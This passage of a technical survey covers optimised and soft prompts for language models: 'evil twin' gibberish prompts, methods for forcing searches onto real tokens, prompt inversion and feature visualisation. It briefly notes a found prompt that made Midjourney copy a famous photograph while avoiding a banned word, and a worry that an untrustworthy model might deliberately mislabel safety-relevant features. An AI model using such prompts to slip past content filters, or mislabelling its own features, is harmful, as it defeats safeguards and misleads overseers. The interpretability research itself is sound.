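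Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested the mechanism more precisely in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, using an artificial task in which they could calculate the best attack from the angles between features. The attacks that gradient descent found had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with the calculated ones. When the network had enough dimensions to keep its classes perpendicular, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Attacks transferred between separately trained networks 98% of the time when the training data forced the networks to arrange their features in the same way, and 5% of the time when it did not.

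The evidence from realistic networks is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output and checked whether the angles between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the remaining classes. The correlation was 0.89 when the ten classes shared two dimensions, but only 0.16 when they had ten dimensions. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but haven't shown that it is necessary. Neither study tested the input embeddings of a language model.

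If superposition is the cause, an optimised vector contains small amounts of many real features. A person could name each one, but most would be unrelated to the output, so a list of several hundred might explain very little. Pena's results are compatible with all of these accounts. Most of the "bark" vector's movement was sideways rather than towards "neigh", and this sideways movement could be meaningless, informative in ways people don't perceive, or interference.

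### Gibberish made of real tokens

Testing an optimised input on a second model would help to show whether it only exploits a quirk of the first, since such a quirk should not work on another model. An optimised vector generally can't be moved between models, because each has its own embedding space, but a string of tokens can. Using a string also removes continuity from the problem, since each of its vectors is exactly a token embedding and needs no rounding.

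*Prompts have evil twins* searched for such strings. The researchers sampled 100 answers to an ordinary prompt from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and looked for another string of tokens that made those answers as probable as possible. This amounts to minimising the KL divergence between the two prompts' distributions over whole answers. The search used gradients to shortlist replacements for individual tokens and kept those that lowered the loss. For comparison, the researchers also had OpenAI's GPT-4 guess the prompt from the 100 answers.

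| Original prompt | Recognisable parts of the optimised string | Divergence, optimised string | Divergence, GPT-4's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the star formation process. | "cation of stars" | 4.4 | 16.3 |
| Name two ways to aerate soil. | "aerate soil", "ways" | 3.7 | 19.4 |
| Create a data model for a driver on a car-sharing platform | "data model for a driver on a car" | 1.6 | 15.9 |

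The divergences are larger than in earlier examples because they cover whole answers instead of a single token. The rest of each string mixes meaningless pieces such as "Produ", "efect" and "Argaacter" with fragments of other languages. The researchers call these strings evil twins because they have nearly the same effect as the original prompt but look like nonsense.

Across 100 prompts, the optimised string was closer to the original than GPT-4's guess was in 92% of cases when the search started from a GPT-4 suggestion, and in 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens. The 92% figure favours the search, which could start with GPT-4's words and improve on them. GPT-4's guesses are also a modest standard for natural language. For the soil prompt, GPT-4's guess asked how to aerate soil in a garden but left out the request for two ways, so a careful paraphrase might have scored much better.

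The strings also worked on other models. The researchers gave 100 of them to each model, and GPT-4 rated whether each response faithfully answered the original prompt. It gave the top rating to 75 responses from Google's Gemini Pro, 62 from GPT-4 and 36 from Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, compared with 71 from Vicuna-7B itself. A quirk of Vicuna therefore can't fully explain why the strings work, but the result doesn't show that the models share features people can't perceive. Any competent model might guess the request from "aerate soil" and "ways" in a jumble of characters.

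In an appendix, the researchers dropped the restriction to real tokens. For one prompt and Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, they started from random embedding vectors and trained a soft prompt on the same objective. As they used more sampled answers, the soft prompt's divergence from the original prompt on new answers got closer to zero. The soft prompt reproduced the original prompt's effect on the model, but this is not evidence that it recovered the wording.

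Using real tokens therefore doesn't guarantee a readable prompt. An evil twin's nearest-token reading is exact, with no discretisation gap, but can still be largely nonsense. This outcome is likely because Vicuna's 32,000-token vocabulary can form about $10^{45}$ strings of ten tokens, and only a minute fraction are sentences. A search that accepts a near match has a vast amount of nonsense to choose from, much as a continuous search does.

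### What the gibberish contains

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) replied that such strings are less opaque than they look. They had Pythia-6.9B continue fragments of Wikipedia sentences, searched for ten-token strings that produced exactly the same continuations, and analysed 208 successful strings.

In 73% of the strings, the researchers could delete at least one token without changing the continuation, and these strings lost an average of 2.6 of their ten tokens. The search has to fill a fixed number of positions, so it includes tokens that aren't needed. Nearly half of the deleted tokens were digits, punctuation, code fragments or similar, compared with about a quarter of the tokens that remained.

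The last token was almost impossible to delete or replace, and it usually led naturally into the continuation. For example, one string containing "autoimmune" and "antibodies" ended in "they", and the model continued it with "attack the body's own tissues". Most pairs of adjacent tokens within the strings never occur in Pythia's training data, but the pair joining a string to its continuation was typically about as common as pairs in ordinary text.

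For each remaining token, the researchers tried 10,000 common substitutes. Some tokens were fillers that hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace, even though deleting them changed the output. Others were keywords with few substitutes, often related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Sometimes a substitution changed the output sensibly. In one string, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the output from "the largest city in Arizona" to the largest city in Canada.

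These results seem to conflict with *Prompts have evil twins*, which found that the optimised strings depended on their individual tokens even more than natural prompts did, but the two tests differ. The earlier paper replaced each token with a single marker for unknown text and measured any shift in the probabilities of whole answers. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried thousands of ordinary tokens as replacements and checked only whether the most likely continuation stayed the same. A replacement can shift the probabilities considerably without changing the most likely continuation, so the first test can detect effects that the second does not.

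Natural prompts showed a similar pattern. On average, the researchers could delete 61% of a prompt's tokens without changing the continuation, often leaving little more than a list of words. Optimised strings may therefore look strange partly because the search need not include words that make a sentence grammatical but don't affect the continuation. Another reason is that the strings mix languages. One evil twin of "When were atomic weapons first used?" contains the Spanish word for "when", the word "nuclear" and the beginning of the Russian verb "to use", so a reader who knows only English would understand only one of the three.

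The four researchers also marked which tokens looked important. These tokens had a median of 2 working substitutes, against 15 for the rest, so the researchers' judgement was informative. But they knew the continuation when they marked the tokens. A faithful reading requires predicting the continuation from the tokens, which is harder than recognising relevant tokens once the continuation is known.

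One could test this by showing people only the strings and asking them to pick the right continuation from several. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes comparable experiments with images, in which people chose the label they thought a computer would give to an adversarial image. For most of the images, they chose correctly at rates well above chance.

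## Forcing the search to end on real tokens

An optimised vector that equals a token embedding converts directly to text. People can also edit real tokens by hand, type them into a service that accepts only text, and try them on a model with a different embedding matrix. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep the convenience of gradient descent and still finish with a hard prompt, which consists of real tokens.

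### Why rounding at the end isn't enough

The simplest method is to train a soft prompt freely and replace each vector with its nearest token afterwards. A toy example shows how this creates a discretisation gap. Suppose embeddings have a single coordinate and the vocabulary has three tokens, at 0, 1 and 3. The network adds its two inputs, and the target is a sum of 3:

$$\mathcal{L}(e_1, e_2) = (e_1 + e_2 - 3)^2 .$$

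Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent moves both inputs equally and stops at (1.5, 1.5) with zero loss. The nearest token to 1.5 is at 1, so rounding gives (1, 1). The sum is then 2 and the loss is 1.

The tokens at 0 and 3 form a perfect hard prompt because they add up to the target. Rounding missed it because it treats each vector separately, while the output depends on how they combine. If the vocabulary had contained only the tokens at 0 and 1, (1, 1) would have been the best possible answer. A better search may therefore close only part of a discretisation gap, because the rest comes from the limits of the vocabulary.

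### Penalising distance from the nearest token

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, searched for inputs that make a GPT model produce a chosen token. They remarked that most of embedding space lies between tokens and that they didn't want a solution there. Rumbelow later summarised the method in a comment:

1. Start the vectors at the centres of clusters of token embeddings, or close to the target token.
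2. Use gradient descent to make the target more probable.
3. Hold every vector at length 1 throughout.
4. Penalise each vector's distance from its nearest token.

With a squared distance, the objective for target token $y$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(e) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid e) + \lambda \sum_k \min_i \lVert e_k - E_i \rVert^2 .$$

The weight $\lambda$ is hard to set. In a one-dimensional example, token A is at 0, token B is at 1, and the vector starts at A. The task loss falls at a constant rate $s$ towards B. At position $x$ the penalty pulls the vector back with strength $2\lambda x$, so if $s < \lambda$, the vector stops at $x = s/2\lambda$, less than halfway to B. If $s > \lambda$, it escapes A's neighbourhood. A strong penalty therefore preserves the starting token, while a weak one lets the vector settle between tokens. Even a well-chosen penalty rarely puts the vector exactly on a token,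 because the penalty's pull vanishes there and the task's pull usually doesn't, so the experimenter still has to round at the end.

Pena's distance penalty kept "bark" at "bark", a problem that starting at cluster centres avoids. But Rumbelow and Watkins found that the tokens nearest to these centres were often the same few odd strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp". Many of these strings lie near the middle of all the embeddings. A distance penalty might therefore pull the vectors towards them at first, although fixing the lengths at 1 changes which token is nearest.

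Rumbelow suggested that another project had probably failed to get meaningful results because it used no distance penalty. The evidence for this is thin, since Pena used one and still got uninterpretable results. Khashabi and colleagues also used one to produce their wayward prompts, so staying near real tokens doesn't make a reading faithful. *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature*, a later write-up of a different method, describes Rumbelow and Watkins's technique as needing a lot of tuning and producing prompts that "weren't very sensible", and compares the prompts to adversarial examples. Rumbelow and Watkins had cautioned that they weren't optimising for realistic inputs.

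One commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* tried a stricter version that let the search change only a few tokens of a paragraph about COVID. The search made GPT-2 predict " 74" as the next token with more than 99.5% probability, partly by inserting "74" into a sentence about mild illness. This is easy to understand, since language models tend to repeat recent text, but it doesn't show what the model associates with 74. When the commenter penalised repetition, the task became much harder.

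### Taking the gradient at real tokens

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, keep two versions of the prompt. One is a list of free vectors $P$, and the other is its projection $P'$, in which each vector has become its nearest token embedding. Their algorithm, PEZ, starts $P$ at randomly chosen token embeddings and repeats these steps:

1. Project the free vectors onto their nearest tokens: $P' = \mathrm{Proj}_E(P)$.
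2. Run the model on $P'$ and compute the gradient there: $g = \nabla_{P'}\mathcal{L}(P')$.
3. Apply that gradient to the free vectors: $P \leftarrow P - \gamma g$, where $\gamma$ is the step size.

After the last step, PEZ projects once more and returns the tokens. PEZ runs the network only on real token embeddings, so the search can't exploit the network's behaviour on vectors between them.

The free copy matters because it accumulates small steps. Some earlier methods projected after every update and discarded the remainder. With tokens at 0 and 1 and steps of 0.1, such a method moves to 0.1 and rounds back to 0 every time. PEZ adds up the steps in the free copy, which crosses the halfway point on the sixth step. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that PEZ worked at learning rates from 0.001 to 100, while two methods that project after every update did about as well as a random prompt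 at low rates.

The drawback is that the gradient at one token gives the slope there, not the loss at the next token. In the toy problem, PEZ started from (0, 0) soon reaches (1, 1). The sum is still too small, so the gradient pushes both copies up until they pass 2 and round to (3, 3). The loss there is 9, and the gradient pushes them back down. The search alternates between these two pairs and never reaches (0, 3). If it starts from (1, 3), the sum is too large, so both copies drift down and soon round to (0, 3), where the loss is zero. It therefore makes sense to try several starting points and keep the best prompt found.

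Wen and colleagues tested ten-token prompts on GPT-2 Large:

| Task | Accuracy with no prompt | PEZ | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 80.8% | 88.1% | 93.4% |
| AGNews (news topics) | 58.3% | 77.1% | 92.8% |

PEZ kept 58% of the soft prompt's improvement on SST-2 and 54% on AGNews. The soft prompt came from a separate search, so the shortfall measures what is lost when the search takes the vocabulary into account from the start. Some of that loss may come from PEZ missing better hard prompts.

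The prompts weren't coherent English. One for SST-2 contained "negative", "immature", "energetic" and "screenplay" among repeated fragments of "Hollywood". The search started from the class labels, but every token moved away from its starting point during training, so the search must have returned to "negative" because it was useful. Like the class labels in Lester and colleagues' prompts, these words reveal the topic but not the instruction.

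### What real tokens gain

Restricting the search to tokens can make a prompt work better outside the setting in which it was trained. Wen and colleagues also searched for eight-token descriptions of images, using CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches a picture. They then gave the descriptions to the image generator Stable Diffusion and measured how similar its pictures were to the originals. On one collection of images, PEZ prompts scored 0.697 and soft prompts 0.408, even though the generator used the same text encoder as the CLIP model in the search. The soft prompts apparently raised CLIP's score in ways that didn't carry over to generating pictures.

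Text prompts that PEZ found on GPT-2 Large also worked on OPT-6.7B, a larger model from Meta, raising its SST-2 accuracy from 58.7% to an average of 71.7%. Accuracy varied a lot across the five prompts tested, with a standard deviation of about 7 points.

Some of the image prompts are partly readable. One for a campsite under the stars included "milkyway" and "campfire". Others depend on tokens whose role a reader couldn't guess. A prompt for a surfer inside a wave included "regrann", which isn't an English word and has no obvious link to surfing, but without it the generator didn't draw a coherent picture with only one person. Wen and colleagues also found a prompt that made the commercial generator Midjourney reproduce a famous photograph of an Afghan girl without using the banned word "Afghan", so checking the tokens for banned words would not have caught it.

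### Mixing tokens and sharpening the mixture

Relaxation replaces the single token embedding at each position with an average of token embeddings, $\sum_i p_i E_i$, where the weights $p_i$ are softmax probabilities. In the toy problem, putting half the weight on the token at 0 and half on the token at 3 gives an input of 1.5. Doing this in both positions brings the loss to zero.

This mixture is hard to turn back into tokens. The token nearest to 1.5 is the one at 1, which has no weight in the mixture. Sampling a token for each position according to the weights gives the correct pair half the time. The other half of the samples are (0, 0) or (3, 3), each with a loss of 9, so the average loss is 4.5.

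The Gumbel-softmax relaxation addresses this by training on noisy inputs that resemble individual draws. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, used it to search for text that fools a model, as did *Knowing When to Stop* (2019). For each token $i$, the procedure draws a number $u_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

$$g_i = -\log(-\log u_i), \qquad \tilde{x}_i = \frac{\exp\left((\log p_i + g_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau\right)} .$$

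The model receives the average of the token embeddings weighted by $\tilde{x}$. With the noise $g_i$, the probability that token $i$ has the largest value of $\log p_i + g_i$ is exactly $p_i$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the token with the largest value dominates the average.

If two tokens have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and their noise values are 0.2 and 0.5, their noisy scores are about −0.16 and −0.70. At $\tau = 1$ the first token gets 63% of the weight, and at $\tau = 0.1$ it gets 99.6%. As the temperature approaches zero, the input becomes a single token drawn with the intended probability.

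In the toy problem, a low temperature exposes the flaw in the half-and-half mixture because the model now receives inputs close to (0, 0) and (3, 3), which add to the loss. The search can lower the average loss to zero by shifting the weight to 0 in one position and to 3 in the other. This sharpening matters because Guo and colleagues draw each position's token independently, so positions whose weight is still spread over several tokens can produce combinations that don't belong together.

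However, low temperatures make the gradients erratic. With two tokens, a weight $w$ changes with its own score at the rate $w(1-w)/\tau$. In the example, that rate is 0.23 at $\tau = 1$ and only 0.04 at $\tau = 0.1$. If the two noisy scores had been equal, the rates would have been 0.25 and 2.5. At low temperature, most draws therefore carry almost no information about how to improve the scores, while a few produce very large steps. One compromise is to start at a high temperature and lower it gradually.

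*Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) describes another, the straight-through variant, which gives the model a real token in the forward pass and uses the soft weights only to compute the gradient. The gradient is biased because it belongs to a slightly different input from the one the model received. PEZ similarly computes a gradient at one point and applies it at another.

### Searching for a one-word label

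In *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent*, Schulz and Fallows optimise a mixture of tokens that is meant to become a label for a feature, a quantity inside a model that is active on some tokens and inactive on others. They use a language model only to rate labels, not to propose them, because they worry that an untrustworthy model might deliberately label safety-relevant features badly. Llama-3-8B-Instruct receives a text, a token from that text and a candidate label, and rates whether the token is an example of the labelled concept. Gradient descent changes the label until the ratings match the feature's activity.

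The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{acc}} + \lambda_{\text{ent}} \Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big) + \lambda_{\text{KL}} \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i} .$$

The first term penalises wrong ratings. The second is the entropy of the mixture, which is zero when one token has all the weight and grows as the weight spreads out. The third is a KL divergence that measures naturalness, where $q$ is the model's prediction of which token would appear at the label's position.

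The last two terms partly work against each other. Writing $H$ for the entropy, the KL divergence equals $-H - \sum_i p_i \log q_i$, so together they give

$$(\lambda_{\text{ent}} - \lambda_{\text{KL}})\,H \;-\; \lambda_{\text{KL}} \sum_i p_i \log q_i .$$

The entropy cancels completely when the two weights are equal, and in two of the four successful runs both were 0.2. Any pressure towards a single token in those runs came from the accuracy term and from the remaining sum, which favours the token to which the model assigns the highest probability.

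Schulz and Fallows tested the method on artificial features, deciding in advance which tokens should count as active. The label for animals became "animal" after about 500 steps, though "rabbit" briefly gained weight along the way. The label for digits and number words was "number". For Chinese text, it was the Chinese word for "Chinese", although the rest of the prompt was in English and the English word had led for a while. For mammals, it was the word fragment "mamm".

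Two attempts failed. When the training text contained few animals other than mammals, the label for mammals became "animal", because the broader word was rarely wrong. A palindrome feature ended with the label "a", because Llama couldn't reliably recognise palindromes even when given the correct label, so a good label had no advantage. The researchers also adjusted the settings by hand for each feature and didn't establish whether one configuration would work for all of them.

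These labels are readable largely because each is a single token. The search cannot assemble fragments that work only in combination, and the token it finds has to work as a label in an ordinary question. With a single position, one could also try every token in the vocabulary to check whether gradient descent had found the best one. That would be worth doing for "mamm", since the vocabulary contained "mammals" but the search never gave it much weight. Longer labels would describe more features, but they would also allow gibberish again.

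### Rewarding text that reads naturally

For longer prompts, several groups have added a reward for fluency. Wen and colleagues weighted fluency at 0.003 and the task at 0.997. SST-2 accuracy hardly changed (88.05%, compared with 88.12% without the fluency reward), but the prompts remained incoherent, including the one containing "negative" and "screenplay".

Patel and colleagues studied the conflict between performance and readability more directly. They require an interpretable prompt to be faithful and scrutable. For faithfulness they propose comparing the soft prompt with its nearest tokens in terms of distance, the model's output or task performance. Distance is the weakest of these, as Pena's "bark" vector shows. For scrutability they use perplexity, which measures how surprising a second language model finds the text. For tokens $t_1, \dots, t_L$ it is

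$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_\phi(t_i \mid t_{<i})\right) ,$$

where $p_\phi$ is the next-token distribution of GPT-2 XL. Lower values mean more predictable text. They planned to minimise the task loss plus a multiple of this perplexity.

A hard prompt automatically passes all their faithfulness tests because it is identical to its nearest tokens. It passes even if a person could not predict its effect from the text.

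Their first experiment used PEZ with T5-small on the yes/no questions of BoolQ. The best soft prompt reached 62% accuracy, while PEZ reached 38%, the same as with no prompt, so they didn't add the perplexity term. Since the two figures add to 100%, the soft prompt may just have switched the model from always giving one answer to always giving the other, in which case this test is weak evidence about either method.

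They then turned to RLPrompt, an existing method that uses reinforcement learning to train a small network to write prompts. It never leaves the vocabulary. These are their results for five-token prompts on SST-2:

| Weight on accuracy | Weight on perplexity | Accuracy | Sample prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 81% | Role Owner Media Widget profoundly |
| 1 | 0.01 | 71% | Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely |
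| 0 | 1 | 50% | Site Style Set Style : |

The table supports a trade-off between interpretability and performance on this task, which is a narrower claim than Patel and colleagues' conclusion that the trade-off is fundamental. The last row gives no weight to accuracy, so a result no better than guessing is unsurprising. The evidence for the trade-off is the drop in accuracy from 81% to 71%, and from 78% to 69% for fifteen-token prompts. Even with this drop, the search didn't produce a prompt that anyone would recognise as being about film reviews.

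The fifteen-token prompts turned into strings of repeated words, partly because the perplexity penalty favours predictable text. Once a text contains "Manager Manager Manager", another "Manager" is easy to predict. The penalty worked somewhat better on a second task, rewriting Yelp reviews in a different style. It replaced fragments such as "Ggrated" with words such as "description", but lowered the content-preservation score by about 10%, and the prompts still didn't form instructions.

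### Fluent text unrelated to the task

Khashabi and colleagues argue that a joint objective can go wrong even when the measure of readability is good and the search is perfect. They consider choosing a soft prompt $P$ to maximise

$$\underbrace{p(\mathcal{D} \mid P)}_{\text{usefulness}} \times \underbrace{p(\mathrm{read}(P))}_{\text{readability}} .$$

The first factor is the probability of the dataset's correct answers given the vectors, and the second is the probability, as ordinary text, of the tokens nearest to those vectors. Because of prompt waywardness, almost any text has useful vectors nearby. The search can therefore find useful vectors whose nearest tokens form a fluent sentence. Their usefulness can come from small displacements from those tokens' embeddings, which are lost when the vectors are read as text.

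A short derivation makes the problem precise. Let $U^*$ be the greatest usefulness any soft prompt can have, and suppose that for every text of the given length some prompt with that reading has a usefulness of at least $cU^*$. Let $\hat{P}$ be the prompt that maximises the product. It must do at least as well as a useful prompt that reads as the most probable text, so

$$U^* \, p(\mathrm{read}(\hat{P})) \;\ge\; c\,U^* \max_t p(t) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p(\mathrm{read}(\hat{P})) \;\ge\; c \max_t p(t) .$$

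If $c$ is close to 1, the winning text is nearly the most probable text of its length, whatever the task.

With a large dataset, $c$ may be far from 1, because usefulness is a product over all the examples. An extra loss of 0.01 on each of 1,000 examples gives $c = e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. The objective could then favour a relevant text over a slightly more fluent one, if relevant texts allow better performance. But in the waywardness experiments, correct task descriptions reduced accuracy about as much as irrelevant texts did, so there is little reason to expect such an advantage.

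The loophole exists because the objective measures usefulness at one point and readability at another. Whether a method escapes depends on where it evaluates the task loss:

| Method | Input used for the task loss | Does the argument apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Distance penalty | Free vectors near tokens | Yes |
| Softmax mixture | Weighted average of tokens | Yes, unless one token has nearly all the weight |
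| Gumbel-softmax | Noisy mixture | Less and less as the temperature falls |
| PEZ, RLPrompt | Real tokens | No |

Khashabi and colleagues extend their argument to searches over word probabilities, since a mixture of embeddings is also a point in the continuous space. The argument does not apply to the runs by Schulz and Fallows in which the mixture collapses to one token, because the judge then responds to the same label that a person reads.

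When the model runs on the text itself, an irrelevant sentence is scored only on its own effect, without the hidden displacements. The text can still work for reasons unrelated to its meaning, as evil twins do. For example, Khashabi and colleagues consider searching for an input that makes a question-answering model reply "Joe Biden". They expect gradients to find an input that makes the name more probable but is neither fluent nor a description of him.

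### When the search is at fault

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, attribute unreadable prompts to an objective that leaves out how probable the prompt itself is. For a question $q$ and a desired answer $a$, they minimise

$$-\log p(a \mid q) - \log p(q) ,$$

with $q$ made of real tokens. They compared methods on 371 question-and-answer pairs, using a version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that they had trained to answer such questions. PEZ and a regularised version of greedy coordinate gradient, which uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, both started from ten random tokens. Their prompts made the answer about as probable as the real questions did but were noticeably less fluent.

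So the real questions generally score better on this objective than the prompts the optimisers found. Changing the objective can't have been enough, because the optimisers missed solutions that scored better on it. This also makes it harder to attribute all of Patel and colleagues' poor prompts to perplexity, since some may have come from a search that stopped too early or got stuck.

Nando Tezoh and colleagues replaced optimisation with sampling. Their method proposes a small edit to the question, such as inserting, deleting or replacing a token, and accepts the new version $q'$ with probability

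$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{p(a \mid q')\,p(q')\,Q(q \mid q')}{p(a \mid q)\,p(q)\,Q(q' \mid q)}\right) ,$$

where $Q(q' \mid q)$ is the probability of proposing that edit. The method always accepts an edit if this ratio is at least 1 and sometimes accepts one that makes things worse, which helps it to leave poor solutions. The resulting prompts were the most fluent of all the methods compared, and close to the real questions. They made the answers slightly less probable than the real questions did.

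The comparison was uneven because the sampler started from a fluent question that a second model had generated from the answer, while the optimisers started from random tokens. The researchers report that starting from such a question greatly improves the optimisers' results too. Comparing sampling and optimisation from the same generated questions, and then again from the same random tokens, would separate the effect of the method from the effect of the starting point.

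## Optimising inputs to show what a neuron or feature detects

Feature visualisation, the search for an input that activates one chosen unit as strongly as possible, uses optimised inputs to explain the model itself.

The simplest unit is a neuron, one coordinate of a layer's activations. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so recent work often targets the latents of a sparse autoencoder instead. For an activation vector $x$, the autoencoder computes

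$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Here $f(x)$ has many more entries than $x$, and training pushes most of them to zero while keeping $\hat{x}$ close to $x$. Each entry, called a latent or feature, ideally responds to only one thing. The search then maximises a single entry $f_i$.

Images suit this kind of search because they tolerate small changes. *Sentence Representation with Language Models* points out that a grainy or tilted picture of a toaster still shows a toaster. An experimenter can therefore blur or rescale an image during the search, which discourages solutions that depend on exact pixel values. Changing or reordering the words in a sentence usually changes its meaning, so text has no obvious equivalent of blurring.

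### Early attempts on language models

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, applied gradient ascent to neurons in Imaginet, an architecture with a language model and a visual model. Using the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, they found short word sequences that activated the neurons more strongly than any found by a simple corpus search. The sequences also suggested that the two models differ in their sensitivity to syntax. According to Benjamin Badger's online essay *Language Model Features*, Poerner and colleagues also considered optimising embeddings directly, but thought the resulting vectors were too unlike real word embeddings.

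*What does BERT dream of?* (Bäuerle and Wexler, 2020) adapted feature visualisation to BERT. According to Thompson and colleagues, the Gumbel-softmax approach did not succeed there, and replacing an optimised embedding with its nearest token could leave the target with little activation. This is the same discretisation gap, measured by a neuron's activation instead of task performance. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel, 2023) tried the idea on a larger scale and presented the result as a warning about interpreting single neurons.

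When experiments like these produce an unreadable result, the search may have failed, the rule for turning vectors into words may be wrong, or the neuron may not detect anything that words can describe. Testing the method on a problem with a known answer helps narrow down the cause.

### Recovering a known sentence

One such test is to recover a known sentence from the activations it produces in part of a model. Badger tried this from random starting vectors, on GPT-2 in *Sentence Representation with Language Models* and on larger models in its sequel, *Language Modeling and Discrete Encodings*. The searches below minimised the sum of absolute differences between the activations produced by the optimised vectors and those produced by the target sentence. The target was "The sky is blue", usually with a full stop, except for the trained GPT-2, where it was "This is a prompt sentence."

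| Model | Layers used | What the vectors read as |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, untrained | 1 | "The sky is blue." (with enough steps) |
| GPT-2, untrained | 2 | "The sky is tragedies." |
| GPT-2, untrained | 12 | "biologist Elephant Elephant Elephant Elephant" |
| GPT-2, trained | 1 | Fragments such as "PsyNetMessage" and "Marketable" |
| Llama 7B, untrained | 1 | "leaf leaf Connect leaf" |
| Llama 7B, trained | 1 | "The sky is blue2" |
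| Llama 13B, trained | 2 | "The sky is blue." |
| Llama 30B, trained | 12 | "The sky Stage blueInd" |
| Llama 30B, trained | 21 | "Finally sky established blue instead" |

Badger concluded from the GPT-2 results that trained language models can't distinguish sentences from gibberish, and that training had made the problem worse. The Llama results show that this isn't true of language models in general, because the trained Llama model did better than the untrained one. Badger attributes the difference between GPT-2 and Llama to size. A comparison of two Llama models supports this, since the reading after 12 layers was gibberish for Llama 7B but still recognisable for Llama 30B. But GPT-2 and Llama also differ in other ways, such as how they encode word positions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size.

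The trained GPT-2 also retained the information that identifies the sentence. Słowikowski and Majewski later recovered most of their prompts from its last layer, which agrees with the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that different token sequences almost surely produce different final states. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and a finite number of ordinary training steps. Two sequences can still be made to produce the same state deliberately, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. The theorem also doesn't cover models whose weights have been rounded to a few bits.

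Nikolaou and colleagues used this result to build SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt one token at a time. After recovering the earlier tokens, it tries candidates for the next one until the model reproduces the state recorded at that position. For five GPT-2 tokens this takes at most $5 \times 50{,}257$ trials, about 250,000, whereas there are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ possible five-token strings. A gradient can suggest which token to try next, but SipIt tests only real tokens. It needs the recorded state at every position. The final state alone should identify the prompt in principle, but they leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work.

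### Why the vectors were unreadable anyway

A surplus of free directions can't explain Badger's gibberish. A GPT-2 layer returns as many numbers as it receives, so matching its whole output leaves next to no freedom. A likelier cause is that the output is far more sensitive to some input directions than to others, which Badger also suspected. Consider a toy layer

$$F(e_1, e_2) = (10\,e_1,\; 0.1\,e_2) .$$

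Every input has its own output, so the layer loses no information. Badger usually counted a match as good if its output was closer to the target than the output of a slightly noisy copy of the original input. If the noise shifts each coordinate by 0.05, the output changes by $0.5 + 0.005 = 0.505$. A vector with the right $e_1$ but an $e_2$ that is off by 5 has an output only 0.5 from the target, so it passes, although its error in $e_2$ is a hundred times larger than the noise.

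Gradient descent is also slow to fix that error. With a squared-distance loss, a step size that corrects the error in $e_1$ in one step reduces the error in $e_2$ by only 0.01% per step. This fits Badger's finding that a trained GPT-2 with its output layer attached needed about a hundred times as many steps as an untrained one.

Another experiment suggests that rare tokens were not the only problem and that the vectors were far from the right tokens. Badger restricted the reading to a few permitted words. When only the words of the target sentence were allowed, one trained GPT-2 layer gave the sentence back exactly. But when the permitted words came from "The sky is blue or red depending on the time of day", the reading after 20,000 steps was "day or day blue or".

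This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only inputs made of real tokens. Badger measured the match using the optimised vectors, before converting them to text. If someone typed the gibberish as text, the model would process different vectors, and its final state would almost surely differ.

### Checking a visualisation against every token

Trying every token in the vocabulary finds the single token that most activates a neuron, and takes about two seconds for the smallest GPT-2. In *Language Model Features*, Badger compared this search with gradient descent on the embedding. For the first four neurons of the first layer's output, the search found "Pwr", "Claud", "Peb" and "View", while gradient descent gave "for", "im", "G" and the dollar sign. Applying a softmax at every step to keep the input close to a single token didn't help.

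The same essay reports that neurons in Llama have the same visualisations in models with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights, in several layers, and even before training. This is probably an artefact, though Badger treats it as a surprising regularity. Neurons 0, 1 and 2 gave the markers for an unknown word, the start of a text and the end of a text, which are tokens 0, 1 and 2 in Llama's vocabulary. One of the GPT-2 searches shows the same pattern. Neurons 0, 1 and 3 gave the exclamation mark, the quotation mark and the dollar sign, which are GPT-2's tokens 0, 1 and 3. The procedure seems to have returned each neuron's own number as a token number. That would happen if the code took the position of the vector's largest coordinate and looked it up in the vocabulary. The result would be the same for every model that shares a vocabulary, whatever the neuron detects.

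This example shows why a readable visualisation needs a control. "Called called called called called" seems to show that the neuron detects the word "called", but an untrained network produced the same result.

### Evolutionary prompt optimisation

Thompson and colleagues avoid the conversion from vectors to words by searching over real tokens. Their method, evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), looks for a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens that maximises

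$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i} \log p(t_i \mid t_{<i}) .$$

The first term is the activation of the chosen unit. The second rewards fluency, since it equals $-\lambda$ times the logarithm of the prompt's perplexity. No single $\lambda$ suits every unit, so EPO uses several at once:

1. Start with a population of random prompts, one for each value of $\lambda$.
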